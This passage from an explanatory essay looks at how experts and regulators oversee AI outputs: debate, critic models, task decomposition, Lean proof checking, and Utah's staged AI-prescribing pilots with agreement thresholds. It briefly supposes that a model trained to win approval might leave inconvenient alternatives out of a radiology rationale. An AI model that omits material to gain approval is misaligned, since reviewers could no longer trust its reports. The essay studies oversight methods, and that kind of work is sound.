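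An earlier experiment by Michael and colleagues, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), used human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The single-adviser setup resembles a doctor reading one model's rationale.

In both experiments, the judges knew less than the debaters because the researchers had withheld the text. Specialists have a different problem when they hold a mistaken belief about their own field. The debater who defends that belief has an advantage, because the other has to overcome the specialist's years of training. In 2023, a debater who told the Imperial team that bacterial DNA could take viral tails from outside the cell would have had to argue against the team's own paper. A debate might have prompted the team to check, or it might have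 made them more confident in the wrong answer.

In a critique, a second model lists faults in the first model's output. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, tested this on code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic did alone.

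False reports matter because a critic can catch more errors without its objections becoming more trustworthy. Suppose critiques led experts to object to 90% of invalid features instead of 60%, but also to 45% of valid ones instead of 30%. The experts would miss fewer invalid features, but an objection would still only halve the odds that a feature is valid.

Reviewers can also check an answer in small parts. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024) found that non-experts did as well as unaided experts once a model had divided the solutions into suitable pieces. A radiologist could likewise check each statement about a shadow in a model's rationale. But the model would also have to include the question of what else could cause the shadow, and a model trained to win approval might leave it out.

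Wen and colleagues note that most tests of such aids have not used subtle, misleading errors. A good test for specialists would include wrong answers that fit their training and right answers that contradict it, and would measure how often each aid changed their minds in each direction.

### Checking without understanding

Mathematicians can sometimes avoid relying on anyone's judgment of a proof. Lean, a proof-checking program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. In November 2026, Lean accepted OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a long-standing claim about paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes, as Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, with its main result proved in Lean,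 according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

A mathematician would have no reason to reject the proof just because she had expected either conjecture to be true or found a step bizarre. She would still need to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. She can do that by reading the definitions and the theorem without following the proof, though she may never understand why the result is true.

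A written proof can be valid even if the model found it by a very different route, so a reviewer can check it without knowing whether it faithfully describes the model's reasoning. Faithfulness still matters for a radiology rationale, because the signs it cites make a disease likely without proving it.

Software tests are a weaker check than Lean because they cover only some of the possible inputs. Problems in Wen's programming task came with about 34 tests on average, while reviewers typically wrote two or three of their own, so a program could pass the reviewers' tests and still be wrong.

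Doctors can check judgments against patient outcomes, but these checks are slow and incomplete. The London screening study needed 39 months of follow-up to identify many of the cancers that readers had dismissed. Treatment can also hide a model's mistake, as it did for the asthma patients.

In some fields, nobody ever learns the right answer, as with the ventures in the MIT Solve experiment, so later evidence may never settle a disagreement between reviewers and a model. Specialists have the most influence in these fields, even though this is where they have the fewest chances to discover that they share a mistaken belief.

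### Relying on a track record

A regulator can also supervise a system less as its record grows. Utah is trying this with an app from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the app prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a sample each week.

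The pilot limits the harm a mistake can do. The app can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and it does not handle severe acne. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases.

Utah's earlier pilots cover prescription renewals. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend a pilot run by the company Doctronic. The state refused on the grounds that a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). It invited the board to examine how often the AI and the physicians agreed.

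About three months into the Doctronic pilot, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic gave the office analyses of cases in which its system and the supervising clinicians disagreed. None of the reported cases ranked above "minor-to-moderate risk" on the published scale used in the analyses. The office did not yet have robust evidence on whether patients benefited.

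In another pilot, for psychiatric medicines, the Utah Department of Commerce requires the company Legion's system to reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 decisions, which allows at most four disagreements. The system must then reach more than 99% agreement on the next 1,000 decisions. Review then moves to monthly random checks.

Agreement with physicians is a reasonable safety test for a system that should do what they do, but it cannot show that the system is better than they are. If physicians were wrong about 3% of requests and judged them independently, a flawless system would disagree with them seven or eight times in 250 requests and would probably fail. Automation bias could help a worse system pass. A system that made ten mistakes in 250 requests would meet the threshold if the physicians noticed only four and agreed with everything else.

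A short record also reveals little about rare errors. If the acne app made a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in 500 patients. The campaign group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that staged designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". Continuous review would give physicians more chances to catch such a mistake, but only if they could recognise it.

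Utah could test its systems against outcomes as well as opinions. For acne, it could record whether each patient's skin improved and whether the treatment caused side effects, including when a physician had rejected the app's first choice. Most of those results would be available within months, far sooner than in cancer screening. If both treatments were safe, the state could make the comparison fairer by randomly assigning some disputed cases to the app's choice and others to the physician's, which would give it evidence about which to trust when they disagree.
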